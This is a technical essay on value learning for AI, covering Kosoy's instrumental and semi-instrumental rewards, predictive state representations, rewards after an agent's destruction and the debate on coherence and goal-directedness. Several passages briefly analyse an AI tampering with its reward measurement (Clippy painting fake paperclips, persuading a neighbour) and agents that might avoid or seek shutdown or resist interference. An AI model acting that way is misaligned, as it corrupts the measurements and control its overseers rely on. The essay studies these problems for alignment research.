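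Observing people's behaviour also can't fully reveal their values, even if they are perfectly rational. Suppose a person's utility is *u*(X) + *v*(Y), where X is the happiness of people they can affect and Y is the happiness of people they can't. Their choices never change *v*(Y), so it doesn't affect how they compare their options. They would behave the same way whether they cared deeply about the second group, were indifferent to it, or wished it harm. An AI that can affect more of the world than the user can may well be able to affect Y, and would then need to know *v*.

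Wentworth considers this the main conceptual barrier to alignment, which may be too pessimistic about ordinary concepts. He says himself that "tree" refers to a pattern that occurs in many places and helps with prediction, so even an alien with a very different model could recognise it. An AI that has read a lot of human writing should have little trouble with trees. The gardener's "rested" is harder, because its possible meanings differ only in situations she has never had to think about.

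### Demski's case against utilities on complete worlds

Both problems arise because the AI needs a description of the world that it can apply the utility function to. Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, questions whether a rational agent needs such a function at all. He criticizes a view he calls "reductive utility", which holds that a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, that preferences are a function from worlds to numbers, and that a computer could calculate that function to any desired accuracy.

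Demski's alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. It starts from events, meaning anything the agent can think about, such as "the missing person is alive". The agent gives each event a probability and a value directly. Events don't have to describe the world completely, and they can be about tables as well as quarks. The main constraint is that if two events can't both happen, the value of "one or the other" must be the average of their values, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose "alive and happy" has probability 0.3 and value 1, while "alive and unhappy" has probability 0.1 and value 0.2. The value of "alive" is then (0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2) / 0.4 = 0.8. The agent can calculate this without assigning a utility to any complete world.

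Demski also argues that the reductive view rules out some reasonable preferences. Suppose pushing a button is worth 10, whatever the day, and never pushing it is worth −10. A program given a complete record of the future could search for the day of the push, but it would search forever if there was no push, so the utility is not computable. The agent's expected utility can still be easy to compute. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to never pushing, 1/4 to pushing on day 1, 1/8 to pushing on day 2, and so on. Its expected utility is 0 at first. After one day without a push, the probability of ever pushing falls to 1/3 and the expected utility to about −3.3. After three days without a push, the probability is 1/9 and the expected utility is about −7.8. Pushing now is worth 10 for certain, so the agent pushes.

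In a review posted below Demski's essay, the reviewer objects that this depends on a convenient choice of probabilities. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and the push comes on the day the program halts. Simulating any given day is easy, but no computer can calculate the probability that the push ever comes, because that would require solving the halting problem. The reviewer also finds that the proposal offers only a hint of a solution to ontological crises, since Demski doesn't specify the language in which the agent states its events, or prove that such an agent will learn to act well. Demski later said that he had combined three separate points and set up a false dichotomy to illustrate them.

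The strongest part of his argument is that values don't have to be about complete worlds. This makes it easier to state what the gardener or the believer in ghosts wants, but it doesn't make an unobservable reward easier to learn. In Kosoy's example, "the AI is in s₊" is an event with a value of 1, and after any number of steps the AI's odds on it will still be whatever its prior implied. Kosoy's own solution is to assign rewards only to instrumental states, which are defined the same way in every model because they consist entirely of predictions about observations.

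## Instrumental rewards: values defined by what an experiment could reveal

An **instrumental state** is a set of predictions that gives the probability of every sequence of observations for every course of action the AI could take from now on. The states s₊ and s₋ in Kosoy's example lead to the same predictions, so they are the same instrumental state and must have the same reward.

### From one step to infinitely many

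Suppose the greenhouse has a smoke alarm. The AI can blow smoke at it or leave it alone, and then hears either a ring or silence. If we look only one step ahead, the alarm's instrumental state is a pair of numbers: *p*, the chance of a ring if the AI blows smoke, and *q*, the chance of a ring if it doesn't. Every possible alarm is a point in a square whose corners are the four alarms where *p* and *q* are each 0 or 1.

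| Alarm | *p* | *q* | (1 + *p* − *q*)/2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Silent | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Always ringing | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Reversed | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is one possible reward function, for a user who dislikes missed fires and false alarms equally.

Kosoy builds longer states out of shorter ones. With no steps ahead there is nothing to predict, so there is only one state. A state with *n* + 1 steps ahead gives the probability of each observation after each action, and the *n*-step state that follows each observation that can occur. For the alarm, a two-step state takes ten numbers, five for each first action. These five are the chance of a ring, a new *p* and *q* for after a ring, and another *p* and *q* for after silence. A three-step state takes 42 numbers, and a ten-step state takes almost 700,000.

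An infinite-step state is a sequence of these finite states, one for each length, in which each state agrees with the previous one on the steps they share. This is the same as an environment in reinforcement learning. So the instrumental state is the environment as it looks from the present moment, and it changes as the AI acts.

Kosoy proves that for any two different instrumental states, some policy would produce different probabilities of observations. She also proves that a mixture of two states gives the same probabilities of observations as a lottery between them. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the ceiling has alarm A, which rings at smoke 90% of the time, or alarm B, which rings 30% of the time. Smoke then causes a ring 60% of the time. After a ring, the alarm is A with a probability of 75%, so the next state has to be three parts A to one part B, although the mixture started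 out even. Kosoy's construction accounts for this change by multiplying each later state by the probability of reaching it.

### Why the reward has to be affine

Instrumental reward functions must be continuous and affine. On the square, "affine" means R = *a* + *bp* + *cq* for constants *a*, *b* and *c*.

Consider the centre of the square, where *p* and *q* are both ½. The alarm might ring at random. Or a coin toss at the factory might have decided between a working alarm and a reversed one, or between a silent alarm and one that always rings. With only one step to observe, all three stories make the same predictions, so they are the same instrumental state and must have the same value. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a lottery is worth the average of its prizes. It follows that

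R(working) + R(reversed) = R(silent) + R(always ringing).

If this equation failed, the alarm's value would depend on which coin the factory had tossed, and because no observation could reveal that, the reward would again be unobservable.

The product *p* × *q* violates the equation. It is 1 for the alarm that always rings and 0 for the other three corners. The centre would then be worth 0 if the coin chose between working and reversed, ½ if it chose between silent and always ringing, and ¼ according to the formula. The product *p* × (1 − *q*) fails for the same reason. This failure matters more, because that product would suit a user who reasonably thinks an alarm is worthless unless it gets both cases right.

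This user is better off if the model predicts two steps ahead. The two-step state includes the chance that the alarm rings when the AI blows smoke at it and then stays silent when the AI leaves it alone. That chance is ½ if the factory chose between a working and a reversed alarm, 0 if it chose between a silent alarm and one that always rings, and ¼ if the alarm rings at random. The three stories are now different states, so an affine function can give them different values. The affine condition therefore excludes very little that a long enough test could check.

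"Continuous" rules out values that depend on the infinitely distant future. For any positive number ε, however small, there must be some number of steps such that any two environments with the same predictions for that long differ in reward by at most ε. Demski's example is not continuous, because it values somebody pushing a button on some day, however late. A world where the push comes on day one million looks the same as a world without a push for 999,999 days, yet the two differ in value as much as if the push came on day one. The preference would be continuous if the value of a push shrank towards zero the later it came.

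### Every instrumental reward has an experiment

Kosoy's second definition of an instrumental reward uses experiments. An **experiment** consists of a policy π that is certain to stop in every environment and a score *r*(*h*), within fixed bounds, for the history *h* at which it stops. Its average score in environment μ is

R(μ) = E[*r*(*h*)], where *h* is the history that π produces in μ.

Kosoy proves in Theorem 1 that the two definitions are equivalent. The average score of any experiment is a continuous affine function of the instrumental state. Conversely, for any continuous affine R with values between 0 and 1, some experiment has an average score equal to R in every environment, so its score is an unbiased estimate of the reward.

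For the alarm with R = (1 + *p* − *q*)/2, the AI can toss a coin. On heads it blows smoke and scores ½ plus the result, counting a ring as 1 and silence as 0. On tails it leaves the alarm alone and scores ½ minus the result. The average is

½(½ + *p*) + ½(½ − *q*) = (1 + *p* − *q*)/2.

A single score can be −½, ½ or 1½, although the reward is always between 0 and 1. This is harmless because only the average has to be right. Scores outside that range are also easy to avoid here. The AI can score 1 whenever the alarm does what it should and 0 whenever it doesn't, which gives the same average, ½*p* + ½(1 − *q*).

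Kosoy shows that if the reward is always between 0 and 1 and depends on only finitely many steps, the scores can always stay between 0 and 1 too. To keep them in that range, the AI has to choose each action with a probability proportional to how much the reward can vary with that action's result. For example, if a missed fire is three times as bad as a false alarm, the reward is (3*p* + 1 − *q*)/4, and the AI should blow smoke three times out of four.

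For a reward that depends on infinitely many steps, Kosoy starts with an approximation that uses only the first few steps and adds a series of corrections, each of which uses more steps than the last. Continuity guarantees that the approximations converge. The first approximation and the corrections each have their own experiment. The AI picks one of these terms at random, with larger ones more likely to be chosen, and runs its experiment. It then multiplies the score by a constant to make up for the experiments it didn't run. Kosoy arranges the corrections so that the constant is below 2, so her theorem allows scores from −2 to 2. She says this range is not the narrowest possible.

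The proof in the other direction uses a limit on how long experiments last. If a policy is certain to stop in every environment, there is a single number of steps by which it has stopped with a probability of at least, say, 99% in all of them. Designers can therefore plan for a length that the experiment is unlikely to exceed in any environment.

An unbiased score can still be inaccurate on a single run. If the alarm is silent, the experiment gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the average over many runs is close to ½. Each run also measures the state at its start, which the test may then change. For example, blowing smoke at a disposable detector could use it up. The drawbacks of running such experiments are a separate problem from whether they exist.

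### The shuttered box

Kosoy illustrates the idea with an imaginary AI called Clippy, which wants paperclips to exist. Clippy has a closed box with levers on the outside. The levers control mechanical arms that can bend the scrap metal inside, and they make sounds that give Clippy some idea of what is happening. A few mice run around in the box and wreck things. The box also has a window with a shutter, but Clippy can't control the arms while the shutter is open. Opening it makes the arms thrash about and ruin whatever shape the metal was in.

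If Clippy had a reward for seeing paperclips, it would have to open the shutter to earn anything, and opening the shutter would destroy the paperclips. With an instrumental reward, the paperclips count even while the shutter is closed. The reward is the number Clippy would see if it opened the shutter now, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Clippy's best plan is to open the shutter occasionally to learn which lever movements produce paperclips, and otherwise keep it closed.

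An instrumental reward protects against tampering, however, only if the designer can find an experiment that the AI can't rig. Suppose Clippy can paint paperclips on the inside of the glass. The experiment "open the shutter and count" would then give a high score for an empty box, just as a photograph over the lens fools a camera. Scraping the glass before counting would define a different instrumental reward, which paint doesn't raise. But if nothing could remove the paint and Clippy had no other way to examine the box, a full box and an empty one would become the same instrumental state once Clippy had painted the glass, and no experiment could distinguish them.

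### Predictive state representations

Researchers in reinforcement learning had defined states by predictions long before 2019, although Kosoy's short list of related work doesn't mention this research. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) introduced the **predictive state representation (PSR)**. It defines a **test** as a sequence of actions and observations, such as "blow smoke, hear a ring, leave it alone, hear nothing". The prediction for a test is the probability of getting those observations if one takes those actions. A PSR is a short list of tests whose predictions determine the predictions for all other tests. In a linear PSR, the other predictions are weighted sums of the ones on the list.

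Littman and colleagues prove that a linear PSR never needs more tests than the smallest POMDP of the same environment has states. This matters for instrumental states, which would otherwise be unmanageable. Describing an arbitrary environment for ten steps takes almost 700,000 numbers, but five are enough if the environment is a POMDP with five states.

Their example is an unseen object that moves along a row of five cells. The "float" action moves it one cell left or right at random, though at either end it may stay where it is. The "reset" action moves it to the rightmost cell. The AI observes 1 if it resets when the object is already in the rightmost cell, and 0 otherwise. Right after a reset, another reset is certain to give 1. After one or two floats the chance is 0.5, after three or four it is 0.375, and it keeps falling towards 0.2. An AI that remembers only the last ten steps can't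 predict this exactly, because the last reset may have been more than ten steps ago. A linear PSR can, using five tests: a float, a reset, and a reset after one, two or three floats.

The example also shows how an instrumental reward can be about something the AI never observes. Suppose the user wants the thing to be in the fourth cell, one from the right. A reset gives 1 only from the fifth cell. A float followed by a reset gives 1 half the time from the fourth or fifth cell, and never from the other three. The reward for being in the fourth cell is therefore

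2 × P(float, then reset gives 1) − P(reset gives 1).

This is 1 − 0 = 1 in the fourth cell, 1 − 1 = 0 in the fifth and 0 everywhere else. To estimate it, the AI can toss a coin. On heads it floats, resets and scores 4 if it observes 1. On tails it resets at once and scores −2 if it observes 1. In all other cases it scores 0. No single run can show that the thing was in the fourth cell, but the average score equals the correct value.

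### Which POMDP rewards survive

Littman and colleagues dealt with prediction but not rewards. In *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, Baisero and Amato (2021) worked out which POMDP rewards a PSR can represent. Each test on the PSR's list gives a column of probabilities that the test succeeds, one for each hidden state. A linear PSR can exactly represent a reward if and only if the reward is a weighted sum of these columns. This is Kosoy's affine condition applied to a finite POMDP, because a weighted sum of predictions is a continuous affine function of the instrumental state. The row of five cells has five independent tests for five hidden states, so a linear PSR can represent every reward on the cells.

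If there are fewer independent tests than hidden states, some rewards aren't instrumental. Baisero and Amato give an extreme case with only one possible observation, as in Kosoy's example of T₊ and T₋. Every test then succeeds with certainty, so the predictions never change, and no function of them, linear or not, can match a reward that changes.

In their main example, which looks much more ordinary, an agent moves along a corridor of five cells, picks up a load at one end and drops it at the other. It earns 1 for arriving empty at the loading end and 1 for arriving loaded at the unloading end, so it should go back and forth. It observes only whether it is at the loading end, at the unloading end or in between. The POMDP has ten states, one for each position with and without a load. But the load never affects what the agent observes, so the PSR has only five tests and merges each loaded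 state with the empty state at the same position. The closest linear reward gives ½ at both ends whether or not the agent has a load, and the best policy for that reward is to go to one end and stay there.

Baisero and Amato ran this policy for 100 steps at a time. It earned an average of 0.6 on the true task, less than a random agent (1.2) and far less than the best policy (4.5). Of the 63 standard test problems they checked, 8 had rewards that a PSR can't represent. They could solve 6 of those 8 in reasonable time, and the PSR's policy was worse than the best one in 5 of those 6. So the affine condition can fail on simple tasks that nobody designed to break it, and the nearest affine reward may be a poor substitute.

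Baisero and Amato add expected rewards to the predictions. Their reward-predictive state representation includes predictions such as "the reward to expect after a float", and they show that it can represent the rewards of any finite POMDP. In their experiments it led to the same policies as the POMDP itself. But a designer first has to specify the POMDP, including its rewards. The method keeps reward information that a PSR would lose, but it can't help an AI that doesn't know the reward and has no observations to learn it from.

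The corridor agent can tell whether it is carrying anything without a reward meter, because it can remember which end it visited last. An instrumental reward can't be based on that memory, because it depends only on what could still happen, and no future observation depends on whether the agent is carrying anything.

### Values about what happens after the AI is destroyed

Kosoy's bodyguard robot, which can save its client only by stopping the bullets with its own body, is a harder case. The formalism assumes that observations continue forever, so Kosoy adds a special observation that the robot receives at every step after its destruction and never before. The predicted observations are then the same in every state where the robot has been destroyed, so all these states count as one instrumental state with one fixed reward, whether or not the client escaped.

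No choice of that number works. Suppose each step is worth 1 while the robot exists and its client is alive, and 0 while the robot exists and its client is dead. If destruction is also worth 0, the robot has no reason to step in front of the bullets, since it will get 0 either way. If destruction is worth ½, it will step in front of them even when this can't save anyone. It will also destroy itself whenever its client dies of natural causes.

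AIXI implicitly assigns death a reward of 0. Its beliefs include hypotheses whose probabilities for the next observation add up to less than 1. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, and proves that such an agent behaves as if death were a permanent state with that reward. Adding a constant to all rewards normally doesn't change an agent's behaviour, but here it can, because the reward for death stays at 0. The paper shows that an agent that knows its environment will avoid certain death if rewards run from 0 to 1, and will choose it if all rewards are negative. Kosoy's version doesn't have this flaw, because the dead state is one of the instrumental states and its reward changes with the rest.

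Martin and colleagues also found that AIXI can't learn how dangerous its situation is. Each time it survives a risk, it becomes more confident that there was no risk. The only event that could count against this belief is its own death, which it can't observe.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, question whether the missing probability means death. A hypothesis may just make no prediction about what comes next, in which case the AI is ignorant and could assume the worst continuation that its reward scale allows. This difference can reverse a decision, as one of their examples shows. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2 half the time, and otherwise the predictions end there, without a reward. The reward at step *t* has a weight of 2⁻ᵗ. If the end means death, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always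 taking action 2 is worth ⅔. If the end means ignorance, the AI assumes the minimum reward of 1 for every missing step, and always taking action 2 is worth 4/3.

Wyeth and Hutter also let designers assign a utility to each history that ends. A bodyguard robot could then prefer being destroyed while shielding its client from bullets to being destroyed in a ditch. But this is a perceptible value, since it depends only on what the robot observed before its destruction. The utility is the same whether the client then escaped or was shot a minute later.

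To make that distinction with instrumental states, Kosoy considers treating the destroyed robot as a "ghost" that still observes the real world but can no longer affect it. A future with a living client and one with a dead client would then be different instrumental states, and the robot could prefer the first. An AI might come to believe in its ghost without help from its designers. If it has watched a room through a camera for years, a simple hypothesis is that the video continues after the AI is switched off.

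Kosoy calls this idea very fragile. The ghost's observations never arrive, and another hypothesis, on which the screen goes blank at shutdown, makes the same predictions up to that moment, so no experience can favour one over the other. Whether the robot saves its client would depend on which hypothesis has the higher prior probability, perhaps because its program is slightly shorter.

Information about the world after the AI is destroyed has to come from somebody else. Kosoy suggests combining instrumental rewards with her earlier scheme, Delegative Reinforcement Learning, in which the AI can hand decisions to an advisor and so avoids the traps the advisor knows about. While the AI exists, its reward would depend only on the instrumental state, and it would need a safe way to measure that reward. Once it is destroyed, the reward could depend on anything, and the AI would rely on the advisor's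 choices to judge when its destruction is worthwhile. The AI would also help the advisor if the advisor acted to shut it down. Kosoy thinks it plausible that one could prove a regret bound for this combination, but she has not proved one.

She speculates that human self-sacrifice works similarly, with society as the advisor. People who die for others would have learnt from society what a world without themselves is worth. This would explain why individuals sacrifice themselves, but not why humanity as a whole would, since it has nobody to take advice from.

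### Extending a reward stated in one model

A designer would probably start by assigning rewards to the states of a particular POMDP, rather than write down a function on the space of all environments. Each of these states has a corresponding instrumental state, so the assignment fixes R at a few points, and the designer needs to extend it to all the others. The extended R would apply to any model the AI adopts later, so the AI would never face an ontological crisis. De Blanc's method also carries a reward from one model to another, but Kosoy sees no reason to expect it to satisfy the affine condition.

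Rewards of 1 for s₊ and 0 for s₋ can't be extended, because the two states are a single point in the new space. A designer who looks one step ahead also can't extend rewards of 1 for the working alarm and 0 for the other three corners of the square, because the two diagonals would give different values for the centre.

More often there are too many extensions. Suppose the designer has considered only two alarms, a working one worth 1 and a silent one worth ½. Any function ½ + ½*p* + *cq* fits these values, so they don't determine *c*, the effect of false alarms.

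Kosoy suggests, as one option, choosing the extension with the smallest slope, by some measure of size (a norm). Here it would set *c* to 0, and an alarm that rings day and night would be as good as a working one. Several slopes may also tie for smallest. On the square, the natural norm adds up the sizes of the two coefficients. If the designer had instead assigned 0.2 to the silent alarm and 0.4 to the one that always rings, the coefficients of *p* and *q* would have to add up to 0.2. Putting all of it on *p*, all of it on *q*, or splitting it between them would give the same norm. Kosoy expects such ties to be common.

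Her other suggestion is to prefer the extension with the shortest description. By Theorem 1, every instrumental reward has an experiment and a scoring rule. If a computer can carry them out, the length of the program measures the reward's complexity. For the working and silent alarms, the shortest program would probably blow smoke and score 1 for a ring and ½ for silence, which again ignores false alarms.

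Kosoy also mentions averaging over all the extensions, with more weight on the simpler ones. This would do better in the example. The alarm that always rings is worth 1 + *c*, so if rewards can't exceed 1, *c* can't be positive. False alarms therefore lower the alarm's value in every extension where they affect it, and so also in the average. How much they lower it would depend on the programming language used to measure the length of the programs.

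## Semi-instrumental rewards: values that also depend on the past

An instrumental reward depends only on what could still happen, but some human values also depend on the past. Suppose that last week the AI heard the user promise a box of tomatoes to one of two neighbours, Ann or Ben, and that it has since sent the box by courier. Whether the user has kept the promise depends on which neighbour the user named and on where the box is now, which the AI can't see.

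Kosoy calls a reward **semi-instrumental** if it has the form R(*h*, μ), where *h* is the history so far and μ is the current instrumental state. For each history, the reward must be a continuous affine function of μ, but it can vary with *h* in any way.

Suppose both neighbours are honest, and the AI can ask them only whether the box has arrived. Let *a* be the chance that Ann would say yes if the AI phoned her, and *b* the chance that Ben would. The reward is *a* if the promise was to Ann and *b* if it was to Ben.

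| Where the box is | *a* | *b* | Reward after a promise to Ann | Reward after a promise to Ben |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With Ann | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| With Ben | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A perceptible reward can't reproduce this table, because until the AI phones someone, its history is the same whether the box is with Ann or lost. An instrumental reward can't either, because it would have to give the same numbers in the last two columns. The sum of a perceptible and an instrumental reward also fails, because moving the box from Ben to Ann would change the sum by the same amount after either promise. In the table, the move adds 1 after a promise to Ann and subtracts 1 after a promise to Ben.

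Debts work the same way. If the user borrowed £100 from Ann, a £100 payment to her settles the debt. If the user borrowed it from Ben, the same payment is a gift to Ann and the user still owes Ben.

The history in R(*h*, μ) is the AI's, not the user's. A promise the user made before switching the AI on is in *h* only if the user mentions it later. If the user never mentions it and the promise left no trace, the reward can't depend on it.

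### How the three classes are related

Every perceptible reward is semi-instrumental, because it is constant in μ and therefore affine in μ. Every instrumental reward is also semi-instrumental, because it is the special case that does not depend on *h*.

Neither of the two smaller classes contains the other. Healthy and rotten roots can follow the same history, so a reward for healthy roots is instrumental but not perceptible. For the opposite case, take the original greenhouse, where the colour of the leaves each evening depends only on that day's feed. A green evening and a yellow evening leave the AI with exactly the same future, so they are the same instrumental state. The simplest reward in the greenhouse, 1 for a green day and 0 for a yellow one, is therefore perceptible but not instrumental. (It could be instrumental if the AI could photograph the leaves again before the next feed,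 since the two evenings would then lead to different pictures.)

Kosoy also uses a restricted kind of semi-instrumental reward, which depends on the latest observation but not on the rest of the history. In her example, a robot has to sort solid gold and solid silver balls into bins by weight. It sees the colour and position of each ball but doesn't know which metal is heavier until it does an experiment. The same arrangement of balls earns a high reward if gold is heavier and a low one if silver is, so the robot can see everything in the room and still not know its reward.

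### What the AI has to remember

An instrumental reward has a single experiment whose average score equals the reward. A semi-instrumental reward needs an experiment for each history, with its own policy π*ₕ* and score *rₕ*:

R(*h*, μ) = E[*rₕ*(*h*′)], where *h*′ is the history that π*ₕ* produces in μ.

After a promise to Ann, the experiment is to phone Ann and score 1 if she says yes. After a promise to Ben, the experiment is to phone Ben instead. Both experiments are easy, but the AI has to remember the promise to know which one to run.

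Suppose the AI loses its record of the promise and considers both neighbours equally likely. It can phone them both and learn for certain that Ann has the box, but its estimate of the reward will stay at ½ however many calls it makes. Kosoy warns that an AI that forgets its history may never be able to estimate the reward again. An AI with an instrumental reward doesn't have this problem, because it can run the same experiment again even after losing all its records.

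The loss is permanent only if the promise left no other trace. If Ann remembers the promise and the AI can ask her about it, the promise affects a possible future observation, so it is part of the instrumental state. A designer could then replace the semi-instrumental reward with an instrumental one, such as the chance that Ann would say both that the user promised her the box and that she has it. But the AI could raise this new reward by persuading Ann that the user had promised her the box. Persuading her wouldn't raise the original reward, because it can't change what the AI heard last week. This protection depends on the AI's memory being accurate, which the formalism assumes.

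Storing the history usually takes little memory. A record of 30 days in the greenhouse, for example, takes 60 bits. Specifying the reward is difficult because each possible history could have its own experiment. A designer needs a short rule that covers every history, such as "phone whoever the user named".

### A reward that makes any policy optimal

Kosoy objects that the class is too wide because R can vary with *h* in any way. For any policy and any prior, some semi-instrumental reward makes that policy optimal, so maximising such a reward doesn't show that an AI is intelligent.

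To construct such a reward, take any deterministic policy π. Let the reward be 1 if the last action in *h* is the one π prescribes at that point, and 0 otherwise. An AI that follows π receives 1 at every step, so its value is 1, which is the maximum because no single reward is above 1. This is true in every environment, and therefore on average under any prior. An AI that departs from π once, *t* steps from now, loses (1 − γ)γ*ᵗ* in value.

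Let π be the policy of giving red feed every day. An AI that follows π has a value of 1 whatever happens to the leaves. If the wrong feed kills the plants, the problem was unlearnable under the original reward. Under the new reward, the AI can kill every plant on the first morning, keep giving red feed and have zero regret in every environment. The problem is now learnable, but only because the AI can follow π without learning anything about its environment.

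The construction needs a small change if following π could lead someone to switch the AI off. The AI receives no further reward once it is off, so it might get more reward in the long run by departing from π once. The designer can prevent this by giving a reward of 1 only as long as every action so far has agreed with π, so that the AI loses all later rewards if it departs from π even once.

The construction doesn't use the instrumental state μ, so the objection applies equally to perceptible rewards, and requiring that the AI can compute its reward doesn't avoid it. Even a Markov reward is enough if π depends only on the current state, because the reward can be 1 whenever the AI takes the action π prescribes in that state.

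### The dispute over goal-directed behaviour

Shah used the same construction to question a common argument about the dangers of advanced AI. The argument starts from coherence theorems such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which show that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if it maximised expected utility. An agent that violates the axioms can be easy to exploit. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent for any swap it likes. If it starts with an apple, a trader can swap the apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana and the banana for the original apple, and earn three cents. A highly intelligent AI would presumably avoid such losses, so it would look as if it maximised expected utility. The conclusion is that the AI would also be goal-directed, and so would gather resources and resist interference to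 reach its goals.

Shah rejected the last step. A robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that rewards twitching, but it isn't trying to achieve anything and has no reason to gather resources. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* states his argument as two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and some behaviour isn't goal-directed. It calls the argument technically sound but says the argument misses an important connection between coherence and goals. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) concludes that Shah is broadly right, although the issue is more complex than he suggests.

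In December 2019, Kosoy replied that Shah's central point was true but that he had probably misread his opponents. As she understood Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, he was claiming that a goal-directed agent must maximise expected utility. Shah had refuted the converse. She agreed that the claim that an agent maximises expected utility is empty without further constraints, but thought that the situation improves if only instrumental rewards are allowed. She also thought researchers should look for better assumptions under which to study goals, because people may need powerful goal-directed AI to defend them against other AI.

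Grace (2021) disagrees with Shah more directly, arguing in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence arguments do give a reason to expect goal-directed behaviour. This seems most plausible for AI systems that developers train by scoring results. An AI could in principle have a reward for histories in which it trades fruit in circles, but training that rewards it for having more money would soon remove the habit. Shah can accept this, because it depends on how people build AI as well as on coherence. He also thought that people were likely to build goal-directed AI.

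### Narrowing the class

Kosoy suggests that instrumental rewards are a better model of goal-directed behaviour because they depend only on the state of the environment. They rule out the construction above unless the last action leaves a trace. If the greenhouse keeps a log of which feed the AI used, there is an experiment that reads the latest entry and scores 1 for "red". Always giving red feed is optimal for that reward. Without a log or any other trace, no instrumental reward can depend on whether the AI chose red.

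A policy can be optimal for some instrumental reward without being goal-directed, because a constant reward is instrumental and makes every policy optimal. The test therefore has to require a reward under which some policies do worse than others. In the original greenhouse, no instrumental reward meets this requirement once the environment is fixed, because the instrumental state is the same every day whatever the AI does. The restriction excludes both the pointless reward for red feed and the user's sensible reward for green leaves.

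Another approach is to allow any reward but penalise complicated ones. *Goals and short descriptions* observes that a designer could construct a reward that would produce any given policy in training, and looks at how long a description the policy needs. A policy for ten days in the greenhouse must specify a feed after each of 349,525 possible histories. Most such policies have no description much shorter than a full table of those choices, but "start with red and switch after a yellow day" takes one line. "Always give red" is even shorter, so a short description can't be sufficient for having a goal.

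Penalising only the reward's complexity doesn't solve the problem either. *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* points out that a utility function that just rewards a given behaviour can be described in at most a constant number of bits more than the behaviour itself. If a policy takes 5,000 bits to describe, the reward for following it might take 5,010. A user's real values could well take more.

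Kosoy has proposed a definition that compares the two descriptions. A policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least *g* if there are a utility function U and a prior such that every policy π′ that does at least as well satisfies

C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D + *g*.

Here C measures the complexity of a description, and D measures how far the prior is from a standard one. Suppose a goal takes 200 bits, D is 300, and the simplest policy that achieves the goal equally well takes 5,000 bits. Then *g* can be as high as 4,500. If the goal were instead the 5,010-bit reward for following the policy, *g* would be negative. The policy "always give red" also scores low, because its description is too short for *g* to be large.

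This is a better definition of a goal, but calculating *g* requires searching through all simpler policies, and the result depends on the language used for the descriptions. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) uses a more practical measure, which is how well one can predict a decision by assuming that it optimises a stated utility function. The user still has to choose that function sensibly, because if it were the reward for following π, an AI that follows π would be perfectly predictable and get the highest score.

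Another option is to accept the wide class, since promises and debts do depend on the past. For value learning, this may be the best choice when the AI can ask the user questions. Behaviour alone can't rule out a reward for doing exactly what the user does, but a user who says "I fed them blue by accident" gives the AI evidence against it. Someone who valued every action they took would have no reason to call one an accident.

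A designer can also let the reward depend on a short summary of the history. For the tomatoes, one bit is enough to record whether the user named Ann or Ben. The reward can then depend on whether the AI kept its promise, but it can't depend directly on the AI's latest action, which the summary leaves out. The designer has to decide in advance which past events matter, and if the user later cares about other past events, the summary will have to change.

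## What it costs to learn a reward that must be measured

Theorem 1 shows that every instrumental reward has an experiment that measures it, but an AI isn't working on its task while it runs experiments. Theorem 2 in Kosoy's post gives an upper bound on the reward the AI loses by experimenting.

### The ball-sorting robot

The theorem covers cases like the robot that sorts gold and silver balls without knowing which metal is heavier. Suppose the room has a bin for heavy balls, a bin for light balls and a balance. The reward is 1 while the heavier metal is in the heavy bin and 0 while it is in the light bin.

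Kosoy's algorithm is a version of **posterior sampling**, a standard method in which an AI draws one hypothesis at random, using its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. The robot repeats four steps:

1. It draws a hypothesis. At even odds, it might draw "silver is heavier".
2. It follows the best policy for that hypothesis for one episode. The length of the episode is random, with every whole number from 1 to 2T − 1 equally likely, so the average is T.
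3. It stops sorting and runs the reward experiment, which here means weighing a gold ball against a silver one.
4. It updates its probabilities and draws again.

If the balance is right three times out of four, the first weighing moves the odds to 3 to 1, and the robot then draws the wrong hypothesis only a quarter of the time. Ordinary posterior sampling has no step 3, so the robot might never use the balance. Weighing a ball earns nothing under either hypothesis, so the best policy under each one leaves it out.

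Because the episodes have random lengths, any step the robot reaches has at least a 1/(2T) chance of being the last of its episode, so the robot can't spend much time in a situation without measuring the reward there. If the lengths were fixed, a robot whose work repeated in step with the episodes would always measure its reward in the same situation.

The limit on regret depends on four quantities.

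- **Experiment time (t_est)** is the longest time the experiment takes on average, over all starting states and environments.
- **Bias span (τ)** is the most reward the AI can lose in total by starting from the worst state instead of the best one, if it acts optimally afterwards. If the robot needs 20 steps to undo the worst arrangement of balls, τ is about 20.
- **Minkowski–Bouligand dimension (D_MB)** measures how many reward functions are possible. If one needs about (1/ε)ᴰ functions to approximate all the possible ones to within ε, the dimension is D. It is 0 for any finite class.
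- **RVO dimension (D_RVO)**, named after Russo, Van Roy and Osband, measures how little one measurement reveals about others. It is the length of the longest list of states in which the reward of each state could still surprise an AI that had measured all the earlier ones.

The robot has only two possible reward functions, so D_MB is 0. D_RVO is 1, because a single accurate weighing determines the reward of every arrangement. If there were instead 50 arrangements with unrelated rewards, both dimensions would be 50.

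Kosoy proves that as γ approaches 1, the Bayesian regret is at most

C × [(τ + t_est)(D_MB + 1)(D_RVO + 1)(1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ))]^(1/3),

where C is the same constant for every problem. Going from the robot's two reward functions to the 50 unrelated arrangements makes this limit about 11 times larger.

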